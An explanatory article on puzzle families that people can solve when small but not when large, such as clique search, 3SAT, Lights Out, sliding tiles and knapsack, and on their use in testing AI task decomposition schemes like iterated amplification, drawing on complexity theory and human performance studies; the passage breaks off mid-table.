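# Problems people can solve when small but not when large, and their use in testing AI task decomposition

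## Problem families, instance size and building large answers from small ones

People can solve small instances of many problems but not large ones. For example, a person with a pencil and a list of who is friends with whom among ten dinner guests can look for five who are all friends with each other. There are 252 possible groups of five, and the person can rule out most of them quickly, as soon as two strangers turn up in the same group. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a much larger version in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch. In this version, an employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The employee has the full list of friendships and vast computing power, but nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and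 there are far too many groups to try.

This matters to anyone who wants to supervise an AI system on work that people cannot do themselves. People usually train such a system by showing it good answers or by judging the answers it gives, and both require someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses "beyond human scale" for tasks where no single person can give good answers or judge the system's, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Parts of mathematics are now in a similar position. OpenAI released 372 AI-produced results on 6 October 2026, and a day later the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

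One proposed remedy is to build the large answer from small ones that people can work out. Testing this directly on economic policy would be slow, because it takes years to learn whether a policy was any good. A puzzle such as finding mutual friends is more convenient, because people can solve its small cases but not its large ones, and a computer can check an answer at any size.

### Families, methods and checks

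A problem family is a set of problems that share the same rules but vary in size. Each problem in the family is an instance, and its size, written n, is a number such as the guests at a dinner, the tiles in a sliding puzzle or the cities on a salesman's tour. The choice of n needs care. In arithmetic, n is usually the number of digits, because a short numeral can stand for a huge quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which is easy to write down but denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so nobody could count up to it.

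An algorithm is a procedure that reaches the right answer on every instance, given enough time, such as trying all the groups. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but isn't guaranteed to. At the dinner, one heuristic is to start with the guest who has the most friends and keep adding anyone who is friends with everybody chosen so far. This is quick, but it fails if the most popular guest isn't in any group of five mutual friends.

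People often rely on heuristics. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, describes how cognitive scientists came to explain human intelligence partly by heuristics that are reliable only in limited circumstances. Success on small instances is therefore weak evidence of success on large ones. Scaling failure is the point at which a strategy becomes unusable because its error rate or the resources it needs grow too fast with instance size, n.

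A verifier is a program or rule that checks a proposed answer without solving the problem. For the 300 Facebook users, it would check that the two people in each of the 44,850 pairs are friends, which a computer does in an instant. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an everyday example, since a grid can be slow to fill in but takes seconds to check once full.

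A verifier can only check the statement it is given. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, makes this point about Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the person who translates a theorem into Lean makes a mistake, Lean may confirm a proof of a different theorem. Such mistakes are much easier to make when specifying what a large program should do than when specifying a sliding puzzle.

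### How fast the work grows

You can find three mutual friends among n guests by checking every choice of first, second and third guest, which takes n × n × n = n³ steps. Finding the largest group of mutual friends by checking every possible group means checking 2ⁿ groups, because each guest is either in a group or out of it. The table gives both counts and the time they would take a person at one step per second.

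| n | n³ | Time | 2ⁿ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 40 | 64,000 | 18 hours | 1,099,511,627,776 | about 35,000 years |

With ten guests, the n³ and 2ⁿ methods take almost the same number of steps, so someone who had only tried ten would have no reason to prefer either. Doubling the number of guests, n, multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. Faster computers help less than one might expect. At a billion steps per second, a computer finishes the 2ⁿ method for 40 guests in about 18 minutes, but would need about 38 million years for 80.

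Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of n, such as n³, bounds the number of steps, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Fast growth often comes from the method rather than the problem itself. Checking whether two 100-digit numbers have a common factor might take around 10¹⁰⁰ attempts if one tries every candidate divisor in turn. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and carries the remainder forward, does this in at most 500 divisions. So a person who fails on a large instance may be using the wrong method.

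Computer scientists sort problem families into classes by the best algorithm that could exist for them. They measure an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of size n. Four classes come up repeatedly in this subject.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a verifier can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
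- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time.

Each class includes the ones above it in the list. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved whether P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin quote, wrote in late November that one was "not far". A fast algorithm for the search for mutual friends, the shortest tour through a list of cities or the colouring of a map with three colours would yield fast algorithms for the other two and for everything else in NP.

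These classes describe worst cases as n grows without limit, so they don't establish how hard any single instance is. A particular instance can always be solved quickly by looking up an answer that someone worked out earlier. Mole also discusses the computer game Tetris, for which theorists have proved that certain questions about optimal play are hard in the worst case. Their proofs use sequences of blocks designed to be hard, whereas players meet random ones. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that theory and practice can differ in either direction. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the two might differ while existing software still solves the instances people care about. A proof that a puzzle family is hard in general therefore doesn't show at what size people start to fail, and researchers have to find that size by testing people.

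### Splitting a question and putting the answers together

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with the question of which of two public transport designs is better for a city. The first subquestions are how useful each design would be, what each would cost in total, and what might go wrong. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. Construction splits into finding comparable projects, looking up what they cost, and working out how this one differs. An assistant with no view on public transport could answer questions this small. Somebody still has to combine the answers, which involves value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept.

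Amplification means making a stronger problem-solver by letting a person or model call many copies of a weaker one. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human H who works with several copies of an AI model X. To compare two designs, for example, H chooses subquestions, the copies answer them, and H decides between the designs. The method rests on the assumption that H can coordinate the copies well enough to beat one copy working alone. Even a team that does ten per cent better is useful for training. The copies do not have to work at the same time, a convenience that human organisations lack.

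Distillation means training a model to give in one call the answers that the slower amplified system needed many calls to produce. The distilled model would compare two transport designs without going through the list of subquestions. Iterated amplification, or IDA, repeats amplification and distillation. The newly trained model becomes the assistant, H takes on slightly harder questions with its help, and the next model learns from the results.

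Multiplication shows why distillation is useful in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then keep splitting until they reach products that a beginner knows by heart. This works for small problems, but in general the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes the whole tree impractical to run. Distillation lets IDA run only one level of the tree at a time. This relies on a strong assumption, which they acknowledge, that people can split every task at one level of difficulty into tasks at the level below.

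Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into short tasks for workers who lack the wider context, and the term also covers research on that hypothesis. In the transport example, the worker who looks up the cost of past tunnels doesn't need to know about the two designs, or even about the city. It is easy to believe that this works for tunnel costs, but less obvious that it works for a judgment that draws on years of experience. Some skills may be what researchers call obstructions, which are dividing lines that a given amplification procedure cannot cross.

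HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", is the unlimited version. In the original description, *Humans Consulting HCH*, paulfchristiano (2018) imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. When readers of the post asked where the recursion stops, one replied that if Hugh merely passes each question on, the tower is infinite and never does any work. For it to work, Hugh has to answer whatever is easy enough and split the rest into smaller questions. Nobody can build HCH, but it defines what a perfect tree of helpers would answer, so real schemes can be compared with it.

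*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) presents a way to train language-model agents that hand subproblems to new copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. However, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the question of which tasks can be usefully decomposed "remains open". The method in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is instead meant for tasks that do not divide easily, and relies on experts who each rule out wrong answers within their own speciality.

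### Which tasks suit iterated amplification

Evans and colleagues set three conditions for the tasks that IDA is meant for:

1. The aim is to outperform people at the task, or to solve hard instances of it.
2. Nobody can feasibly supply demonstrations or reward signals for superhuman performance.
3. People have some high-level understanding of the task, and can supply demonstrations or reward signals for easy instances.

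Problem families that people can solve only when the instances are small meet the first condition by definition, because the large instances are hard. They also meet the third. For example, a newcomer can learn the rules of a sliding puzzle in a minute and then solve a small one, or at least recognise when somebody else has solved it.

A problem can meet the condition on demonstrations and rewards even if a verifier can check any answer and so reward a correct one. Evans and colleagues explain in a footnote that the problem only has to lack a large supply of demonstrations, or rewards frequent enough for ordinary training methods to work well. A verifier for the 300 Facebook users would reject practically every group that an untrained system proposed, and the system would learn almost nothing from thousands of identical rejections.

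For other families, the condition holds only because the experimenter stipulates it. Fast algorithms for multiplication and for finding the shortest route through a network have long existed, and a computer can produce as many worked examples as anyone wants. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that its test tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". Using such tasks gives the experimenter an answer key, but it also means that someone already knew how to split the problem before the test began.

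Both kinds of family therefore pass, but both can mislead. A scheme that learns to multiply 50-digit numbers by splitting them up has followed a procedure that schoolchildren learn. Its success is little evidence about how it would handle transport policy, which has no such procedure. If the scheme fails to find the 300 friends, that may be because no feasible method, with or without splitting, would have found them. This leaves open when success or failure on such a family is evidence about large questions whose answers nobody can check.

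## Why a method that works on small instances stops working on large ones

When people can solve a family of puzzles only up to a certain size, the limit has two possible explanations. The problem may be hard for every known method, as with the search for 300 mutual friends on Facebook, or a good method may exist and people are using a worse one. Their results can look much the same in both cases, but a scheme that builds large answers from small ones has far more room to improve on people when a good method exists.

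Evans and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of algorithms that solve problems by splitting them. Some, such as those for multiplication, are efficient and solve every instance, and a neural network trained with IDA is unlikely to beat them. Others are so inefficient that in practice they only solve small instances, and a trained network might do better than these by learning a shortcut. To tell which case applies to a puzzle family, you need to know why the human strategy fails. There are six common causes, and more than one can apply at once.

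### The answer is exponentially long

If you have n friends, there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists for a dinner. With 20 friends, writing them all out takes over a million lines. No method can avoid this, because the answer itself is that long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of n disks between pegs, has the same property, since its shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

How hard a large instance is depends largely on what counts as an answer. A short rule gives any single guest list: list number k invites the friends whose positions hold a 1 when k is written in binary. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so list number 5 invites the first and third friends, counting from the right. A person who knows this rule can produce list number 700,000 for 20 friends in a few minutes but would need days to write out all the lists before it, so an experiment that asks for the full list mostly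 tests stamina.

### The search is long and nobody knows a fast method

Now suppose you need only one guest list, but it has to meet a set of demands such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". Each demand names three friends and is met if at least one of its three parts holds. Computer scientists call this problem 3SAT. The answer is short and easy to check, but the obvious way to find it is to try all 2ⁿ lists.

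People do better than that by abandoning a list as soon as it breaks a demand. The work then grows more slowly, but still exponentially. If pruning cut it from 2ⁿ to 1.3ⁿ steps, for example, 40 friends would take about 36,000 steps instead of a trillion, but 106 friends would again take about a trillion. Splitting the search among helpers also leaves the growth exponential. One helper can take the lists with Ann and another the lists without her, and so on, but a million helpers only make up for 20 extra friends.

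Many results in the theory of algorithms relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That grows more slowly than any such cⁿ but much faster than any polynomial.

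The result doesn't help anyone plan a real guest list. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's own settings that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (friends and demands, in the example). That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input so large.

### A fast method exists but people do not use it

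Lights Out, a game Tiger Electronics released in 1995, has a 5×5 grid of buttons that light up. Pressing a button toggles its light and the lights directly above, below, left and right of it. The aim is to turn every light off.

*Winning Lights Out with Fibonacci* (2024) describes the usual method, light chasing, *Winning Lights Out with Fibonacci* (2024) being mainly about a version of the game on a cylinder. On the flat board it works like this:

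1. For every light that is on in the top row, press the button directly beneath it. This turns the top row off.
2. Do the same for the second, third and fourth rows. Any lights still on are now in the bottom row.
3. Look up the pattern in the bottom row, press the top-row buttons listed for it, and chase the lights down again. The board goes dark.

The table below is all that a player has to memorise for step 3. The numbers give positions from left to right.

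| Lights left on in the bottom row | Buttons to press in the top row |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 |

If all 25 lights are on at the start, for example, the first chase leaves only the two bottom corners lit. The table lists buttons 1 and 2 for this pattern, and pressing them and then chasing again solves the puzzle.

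There are 32 combinations of top-row buttons but only seven patterns to learn, because some combinations have no effect on the bottom row once the player has chased the lights down. The 5×5 board has four such combinations, including pressing nothing and pressing buttons 2, 3 and 4. The 32 combinations therefore produce only eight different bottom rows, one of which is dark. If any other pattern appears, the starting position has no solution.

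On an n×n board, the player needs a table of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ bottom-row patterns, including the fully dark row, where 2ᵈ is the number of top-row combinations that leave the bottom row unchanged. When d is 0, every starting position has a solution and the table has its maximum size, 2ⁿ. This is the case for the 6×6 board, which has 64 patterns, and the 20×20 board, which has 1,048,576. Compiling the 20×20 table by trying every top-row combination, at one press a second, would take more than six years.

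None of this is necessary. Pressing a button twice has no effect, and the order of the presses doesn't matter, so a light's final state depends only on whether an odd or even number of presses affected it. Moves therefore add modulo 2, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the player can add rows of the table together. For example, the first row has lights 2, 3 and 5, and the second has lights 1, 2 and 3. Lights 2 and 3 appear in both and cancel, which leaves 1 and 5. The buttons add up to 1 and 2, so the result is the fourth row. The first three rows generate all the others in the same way.

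On a 20×20 board, 20 entries therefore replace a million. There is one entry for each top-row button, recording the bottom row that results from pressing that button on a dark board and chasing the lights down. Finding the combination that clears a given bottom row then means solving 20 equations in 20 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time, does this in roughly n³ steps, or 8,000.

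The chase is worth keeping because it reduces the number of unknowns from 400, one for each button, to 20. Without it, elimination would take around 64 million steps. The human strategy goes wrong in the next step, which is to memorise the outcomes. A model trained to imitate players would learn both steps. Evans and colleagues expect something similar in mathematics, where they think the way people usually solve problems is unlikely to give the most useful decompositions.

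### The best method may be unknown

A better method is known for Lights Out, but in other cases people have been wrongly confident that none existed. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way children learn at school takes n² single-digit multiplications. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960.

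The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, split the numbers in half, as many people had done before, but needed fewer pieces. To multiply 47 by 32, the obvious split uses four products: 4 × 3, 4 × 2, 7 × 3 and 7 × 2. Karatsuba's method uses three:

- 4 × 3 = 12
- 7 × 2 = 14
- (4 + 7) × (3 + 2) = 55

Subtracting 12 and 14 from 55 leaves 29, the sum of the two missing products, so the answer is 1,200 + 290 + 14 = 1,504. Saving one product in four hardly matters here, but the saving repeats each time the numbers are split in half. Numbers with 1,024 digits are split ten times. Using four products at each split takes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, products in total, the same as the school method, while using three takes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The benefit here therefore comes from finding a split with fewer parts, since splitting alone saves nothing.

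In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-digit numbers, and 50 years later Harvey and van der Hoeven published an algorithm that achieves this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that researchers widely believed this was the limit. Then, in October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−δ) steps, where δ is 2⁻¹⁸², so the power of log n is barely below 1.

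A saving this small has no practical use. Constant factors aside, the new algorithm would halve the work only for numbers so long that the logarithm of their length has about 2 × 10⁵⁴ digits. Harvey still calls it an enormous improvement by the standards of the theory, because earlier advances had saved much less than any fixed power of log n. The improvement also reopens the question of how low the power of log n can go.

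Experts have also been wrong in expecting a faster method than is possible. The school method for multiplying two n×n grids of numbers takes n³ steps. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, many of his colleagues were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2, but in November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. The same release settled how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies and which fast multiplication relies on. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, gives the minimum as about n√log n in the standard theoretical model, where the usual algorithm takes n log n. Both results prove that no method can do better. Without such a proof, the claim that a family of problems has no faster method means only that nobody has found one yet.

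### The method needs the whole instance at once

Some strategies depend on seeing the whole problem at once. To find five mutual friends among ten dinner guests, you can draw a dot for each guest and a line between each pair of friends, and you may spot the group at a glance. Since n guests form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the drawing has at most 45 lines for ten guests and up to 4,950 for 100. With 100 guests, the lines are likely to be too crowded for you to see the group.

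A strategy stops working when it requires a person to keep track of more things than they can. Someone who could keep track of 50 lines between pairs of guests would cope with any group of ten, which has at most 45 lines, but not with every group of eleven, which can have 55. The strategy fails because this modest increase crosses a fixed limit.

Written addition avoids this limit. Each step involves only one digit from each number and a carry, as Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. A single step is the same whether the numbers have five digits or 500. Such a method is much easier to divide among helpers than one that depends on seeing the whole drawing.

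### Small errors accumulate

A person may know a correct method and still fail because it has too many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a per-step error rate of 1%, that chance is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

The chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps, which may grow much faster than the instance size. School multiplication of two ten-digit numbers involves 100 single-digit products, so if each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of getting them all right is 37%. For two 20-digit numbers there are 400 products, and the chance is under 2%.

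Language models also make more mistakes on longer tasks, but Raju and Netrapalli found that (1 − ε)ⁿ was a poor fit for the results. They tested three models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list and applying a series of simple sums, with about 200,000 prompts in total. Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that weights earlier parts of the text when a model produces the next piece. If the weights are slightly wrong in the same way each time, the errors build up instead of cancelling, and the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold.

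This leads to a formula in which the parameter r measures the noise and the parameter q is roughly the number of ways the output can go wrong. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares that case, using r = 0.0001, to independent errors at a rate of 0.46% per step. These values are illustrative and were chosen to make the two columns agree at length 100.

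| Length of task | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

With a threshold, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops more steeply. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the model had no general method and that its shortcuts had suddenly stopped working. Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to that kind of conclusion. The formula fitted several tasks closely but failed completely on one. A variant that treats the attention errors as uncorrelated fitted about as well, so the good fit isn't strong evidence that the errors build up in the way the two researchers suggest.

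### Each larger case needs a new idea

The other causes concern methods that apply at every size. Sometimes there is no such method, and solving one size helps little with the next. For example, most people learn a formula at school for equations that contain x². Equations with x³ and x⁴ have formulas too, but each took a separate trick to find, and Abel proved in 1824 that no formula of the same kind covers all equations with x⁵. Ramsey numbers are another example. They give the number of guests needed at a party to guarantee a group of mutual friends or mutual strangers of a given size.

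This cause has no growth formula, because nobody can say how long the next idea will take to find. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether the ideas are really separate. For example, Lights Out players who memorise a new table for each board may well think every size needs its own solution.

### Reading a curve of time or accuracy

An experimenter can test people or AI systems on problems of several sizes and plot time or accuracy against the size, n. Polynomial time grows by a roughly constant factor each time n doubles, while exponential time does so each time n increases by one. The shape of the curve narrows down the possible reasons the method stops working, and changing the test conditions narrows them further.

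| Cause | Typical curve | A change that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | Exponential time, but constant time per line written | Ask for one line of the answer |
| Long search | Exponential time | Allow more time, which raises the largest solvable n only slightly |
| Unused fast method | Often exponential time | Teach the faster method |
| Whole instance needed at once | Accuracy drops near a fixed size | Allow notes and drawings |
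| Accumulating errors | Accuracy falls with the number of steps, sometimes after a plateau | Correct each mistake as it happens |
| New idea for each size | No regular curve | Show a solution for one size and test the next |

A time limit can make a program's failures look like the result of accumulating errors. Suppose that a program checks one guest list per second in random order, that only one list meets the demands, and that the program has an hour. It always succeeds with 11 friends, because there are only 2,048 lists. It succeeds 88% of the time with 12 friends, 44% with 13 and 22% with 14. A plot of accuracy would show a plateau and then a decline, as if errors were accumulating, although the program never makes a mistake. If the program had two hours, the whole curve would shift by one friend, which would show that the time limit caused the decline.

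It is harder to tell whether a problem requires a long search or has a fast method that people aren't using, because the curve describes their method rather than the problem. Lights Out players with memorised tables would produce the same exponential curve at 6×6, 7×7 and 8×8 as people searching for something that has no known shortcut. Their tables have 64, 128 and 256 patterns at those sizes. The 9×9 table has only two, one of them the dark row, rather than the 512 that continued doubling would give, because d is 8 on that board. The 10×10 table has 1,024 patterns, and the 19×19 table has only eight. An experimenter would have a strong hint that the puzzle has some hidden structure if the tests happened to include 9×9, but no hint if they stopped at 8×8.

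Some differences between methods appear only on instances too large to test. The new 3SAT algorithm is subexponential, but on any input that fits in a computer, its running time would grow like that of an exhaustive search.

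## How people perform on puzzles as the puzzles grow

The travelling salesperson problem provides some of the best data on how people perform as a puzzle grows. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, usually shown as dots on a screen. A puzzle with n cities has (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, which is 181,440 for 10 cities and more than 43 billion for 15. Nobody could compare that many, yet people can draw good trips through 120 cities in a few minutes.

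### Tours through up to 120 cities

Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, gave 40 people one problem at each of 12 sizes, from 10 dots to 120. The participants drew their tours with a mouse, could erase any line and had no time limit. The percentage by which their tours exceeded the shortest tour's length rose with the number of dots at first, but levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 dots. The true percentage may be slightly larger, because the search program used to find the shortest tours doesn't always succeed.

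The time people took grew almost in proportion to the number of dots. The fitted line gives 23 seconds for ten dots and three and a half minutes for 120. Some of that time was spent moving the mouse, so five people also traced finished tours, which took no planning. Subtracting their times leaves about 1.1 seconds of thinking per dot. A curve proportional to n log n fitted the thinking time about as well as a straight line, but one proportional to n² fitted far worse. A second experiment with 70 people showed the same pattern.

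People therefore can't be searching through more than a tiny part of the possible tours. According to the main explanations, the visual system does much of the processing. MacGregor and Ormerod proposed in 1996 that people start from the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the dots, and then bend it inwards to include the rest. Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *The roles of the convex hull and the number of potential intersections*, considered the opposite order, from local to global. On this view, people group each dot with its nearest neighbours and then join the clusters. The number of clusters grows in proportion to the number of dots, which would explain why the time people take does too. A third model also uses clusters, but finds them by blurring the picture.

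The skill seems to be specific to short routes. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. They did significantly worse at this, and a simple program that always goes to the furthest remaining dot beat them.

People also do much worse when the picture doesn't show the true distances. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, asked 24 people to find short tours of ten cities, with the travel times written on the lines. The times came from a real map, but the experimenters placed the cities at random on the screen and told the participants so. The tours were roughly a fifth longer than the shortest possible, compared with 11% longer for 120 dots in their true places. Participants had 90 seconds per problem, whereas Dry and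 colleagues set no limit. However, people took only about 23 seconds to draw a ten-dot tour on a true map.

Repeated attempts improve people's solutions, up to a point. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try each of 28 tour problems as often as they liked, and told them the length of every tour they drew. The participants' last tours were significantly better than their first. When they changed a tour, they tended to keep the links that belonged to the shortest possible tour, without being told which links those were. They became worse at this over repeated attempts, and Acuña and Parada suggest that the participants ran out of ideas.

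### Sliding tiles

The 15-puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one gap on a 4×4 board, and the aim is to slide the tiles into order. A 3×3 board has 181,440 reachable arrangements and a 4×4 board has more than ten trillion. People still solved the puzzles reliably in experiments with boards of several sizes. They built the solution in stages, with little searching and without working out how far each position was from the goal.

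A common way to solve a sliding-tile puzzle is to put the top row and left column in order, then solve the rest as a smaller board. On an n×n board, each of the roughly n² tiles travels at most about 2n squares, and moving a tile one square takes a few slides, so the total number of slides grows roughly as n³. A 10×10 board would take about 16 times as many slides as a 4×4 board, which is tedious but feasible.

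Finding the solution with the fewest slides is much harder than finding any solution. The shortest solution of a 15-puzzle never exceeds 80 slides. *A Memory-Efficient Method for Fast Computation of Short 15-Puzzle Solutions* (Parberry, 2015) describes a program whose solutions averaged 65 slides over a million random positions and took 95 at most. On n×n boards, finding the fewest slides is NP-hard. Experimenters therefore test a fast method that people already use if they accept any solution, but a long search if they require the shortest.

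### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, you have to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose that the bag holds 12 kg and the items are these:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value ($) | Value per kg ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |

At each step, the greedy heuristic takes the item with the highest value per kilogram among those that still fit. It takes D and A, skips C because it is now too heavy, and takes B. This bag is worth $14, which is 93% of the value of the best bag, C and D, which weighs exactly 12 kg and is worth $15. Swapping one item for another doesn't fix the greedy answer, because both A and B have to come out to make room for C.

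Sahni-k is the number of items you have to choose by trial and error before the greedy heuristic can complete the best bag. It is 1 here because if you start with C, the heuristic adds D.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The participants found the best set in 37% of attempts, from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. They succeeded less often on problems with a higher Sahni-k. Their first few choices tended to follow the greedy heuristic. On problems with a high Sahni-k, participants who replaced several items at once did better.

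The average bag was worth 97.4% of the best possible value. People came closest to the best value on the problems they least often solved exactly. A likely reason is that some problems have many sets worth almost as much as the best one, so it is easy to get close but hard to find the best set. With only eight problems, the pattern could also be due to the particular problems used.

Those who did find the best set seemed not to realise it. A person can easily check that a set is light enough for the bag, but showing that no better set exists means ruling out all the others.

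### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

Murawski and Bossaerts found that people did worse on problems with more items. However, the problems had only 10 to 12 items (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2019, *Uncertainty and computational complexity*), a range too narrow to establish much about the effect of size. Performance differed much more between problems of nearly the same size than it did with the number of items, and later experiments have tried to explain those differences.

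The problem can be posed as a yes-or-no question: can the bag carry items worth at least some target value? A question about ten items can be harder than one about 50. If the bag can hold 90% of the total weight of 50 items and the target is 10% of their total value, almost any full bag will reach it. If the bag can hold only 10% of the weight and the target is 90% of the value, the answer is almost certainly no.

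Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, describe each instance by these two fractions:

- normalised capacity, c, is the weight limit divided by the total weight of all the items
- normalised profit, p, is the target value divided by the total value of all the items

They generated random instances with 20 to 50 items and ran two solving programs on them. The answer was nearly always yes when c was well above p and nearly always no when c was well below p. The answer could go either way in a narrow band between the two, called a phase transition, and both programs took longest there. With 50 items, the hardest instances had c between 0.40 and 0.52 and p between 0.52 and 0.68.

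Constrainedness is a measure that also applies to other families. For the knapsack problem it is κ = 1 − log₂(S)/n, where n is the number of items and S is the average number of acceptable bags in a random instance. κ is 0 when all 2ⁿ possible bags are acceptable and 1 when on average only one is. The hard instances lie near κ = 1, which with 50 items means one acceptable bag among about 10¹⁵. When there are many more acceptable bags, a search soon finds one. When the average is far below one, the limits are usually so tight that a program can rule out whole groups of bags at once.

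The same band is hard for people. Yadav, Sardina and colleagues analysed the moves of 22 people on 15 knapsack problems with ten items each, and found that they paused longest near the transition. This evidence is indirect because the participants were looking for the most valuable set of items that fit, not answering a yes-or-no question.

Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, put the question directly to twenty people in a brain scanner. Each person answered it for 56 instances, with 22 seconds to think about each. They were right 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The odds of a correct answer were about a third as high near the transition as further away. Whether the correct answer was yes or no made no clear difference, although one suitable bag is enough to prove a yes, while proving a no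 requires ruling out every bag.

*Carsten Murawski's research overview* (2026) reports that similar properties predicted people's speed and accuracy on the travelling salesperson problem and on 3SAT, the problem of choosing which friends to invite to dinner so that a set of demands is met. In 3SAT, the relevant property is the number of demands per friend. With few demands per friend, most searches soon find a guest list that meets them all, and with very many, contradictions turn up early. The hardest random instances have around 4.3 demands per friend.

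An experimenter who makes a puzzle larger therefore has to keep its constrainedness fixed. If the number of friends doubles and the number of demands stays the same, the larger instance may well be easier, and people would appear to improve as the puzzle grows in a plot of accuracy against size.

Trying harder doesn't necessarily help people solve hard instances. Murawski describes an experiment in which people took stimulant drugs such as Ritalin before working on knapsack problems. They spent more time and made more moves, but they searched more randomly and their effort was less productive.

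### Close answers and exact answers

How good people seem to be at these puzzles depends heavily on whether nearly optimal answers count. The table shows three of the problems above or variants of them. For bags, the score is the value of the bag as a share of the best possible value. For tours, it is the length of the shortest tour as a share of the length of the submitted tour. In the last row, the travel times are random numbers that don't fit any map.

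| Problem | Exactly right | Average score | Average score of a random answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 10–12 items | 37% | 97% | 85% | 82% |
| Tour of 10 cities, scrambled map | 4% | 83% | 55% | 61% |
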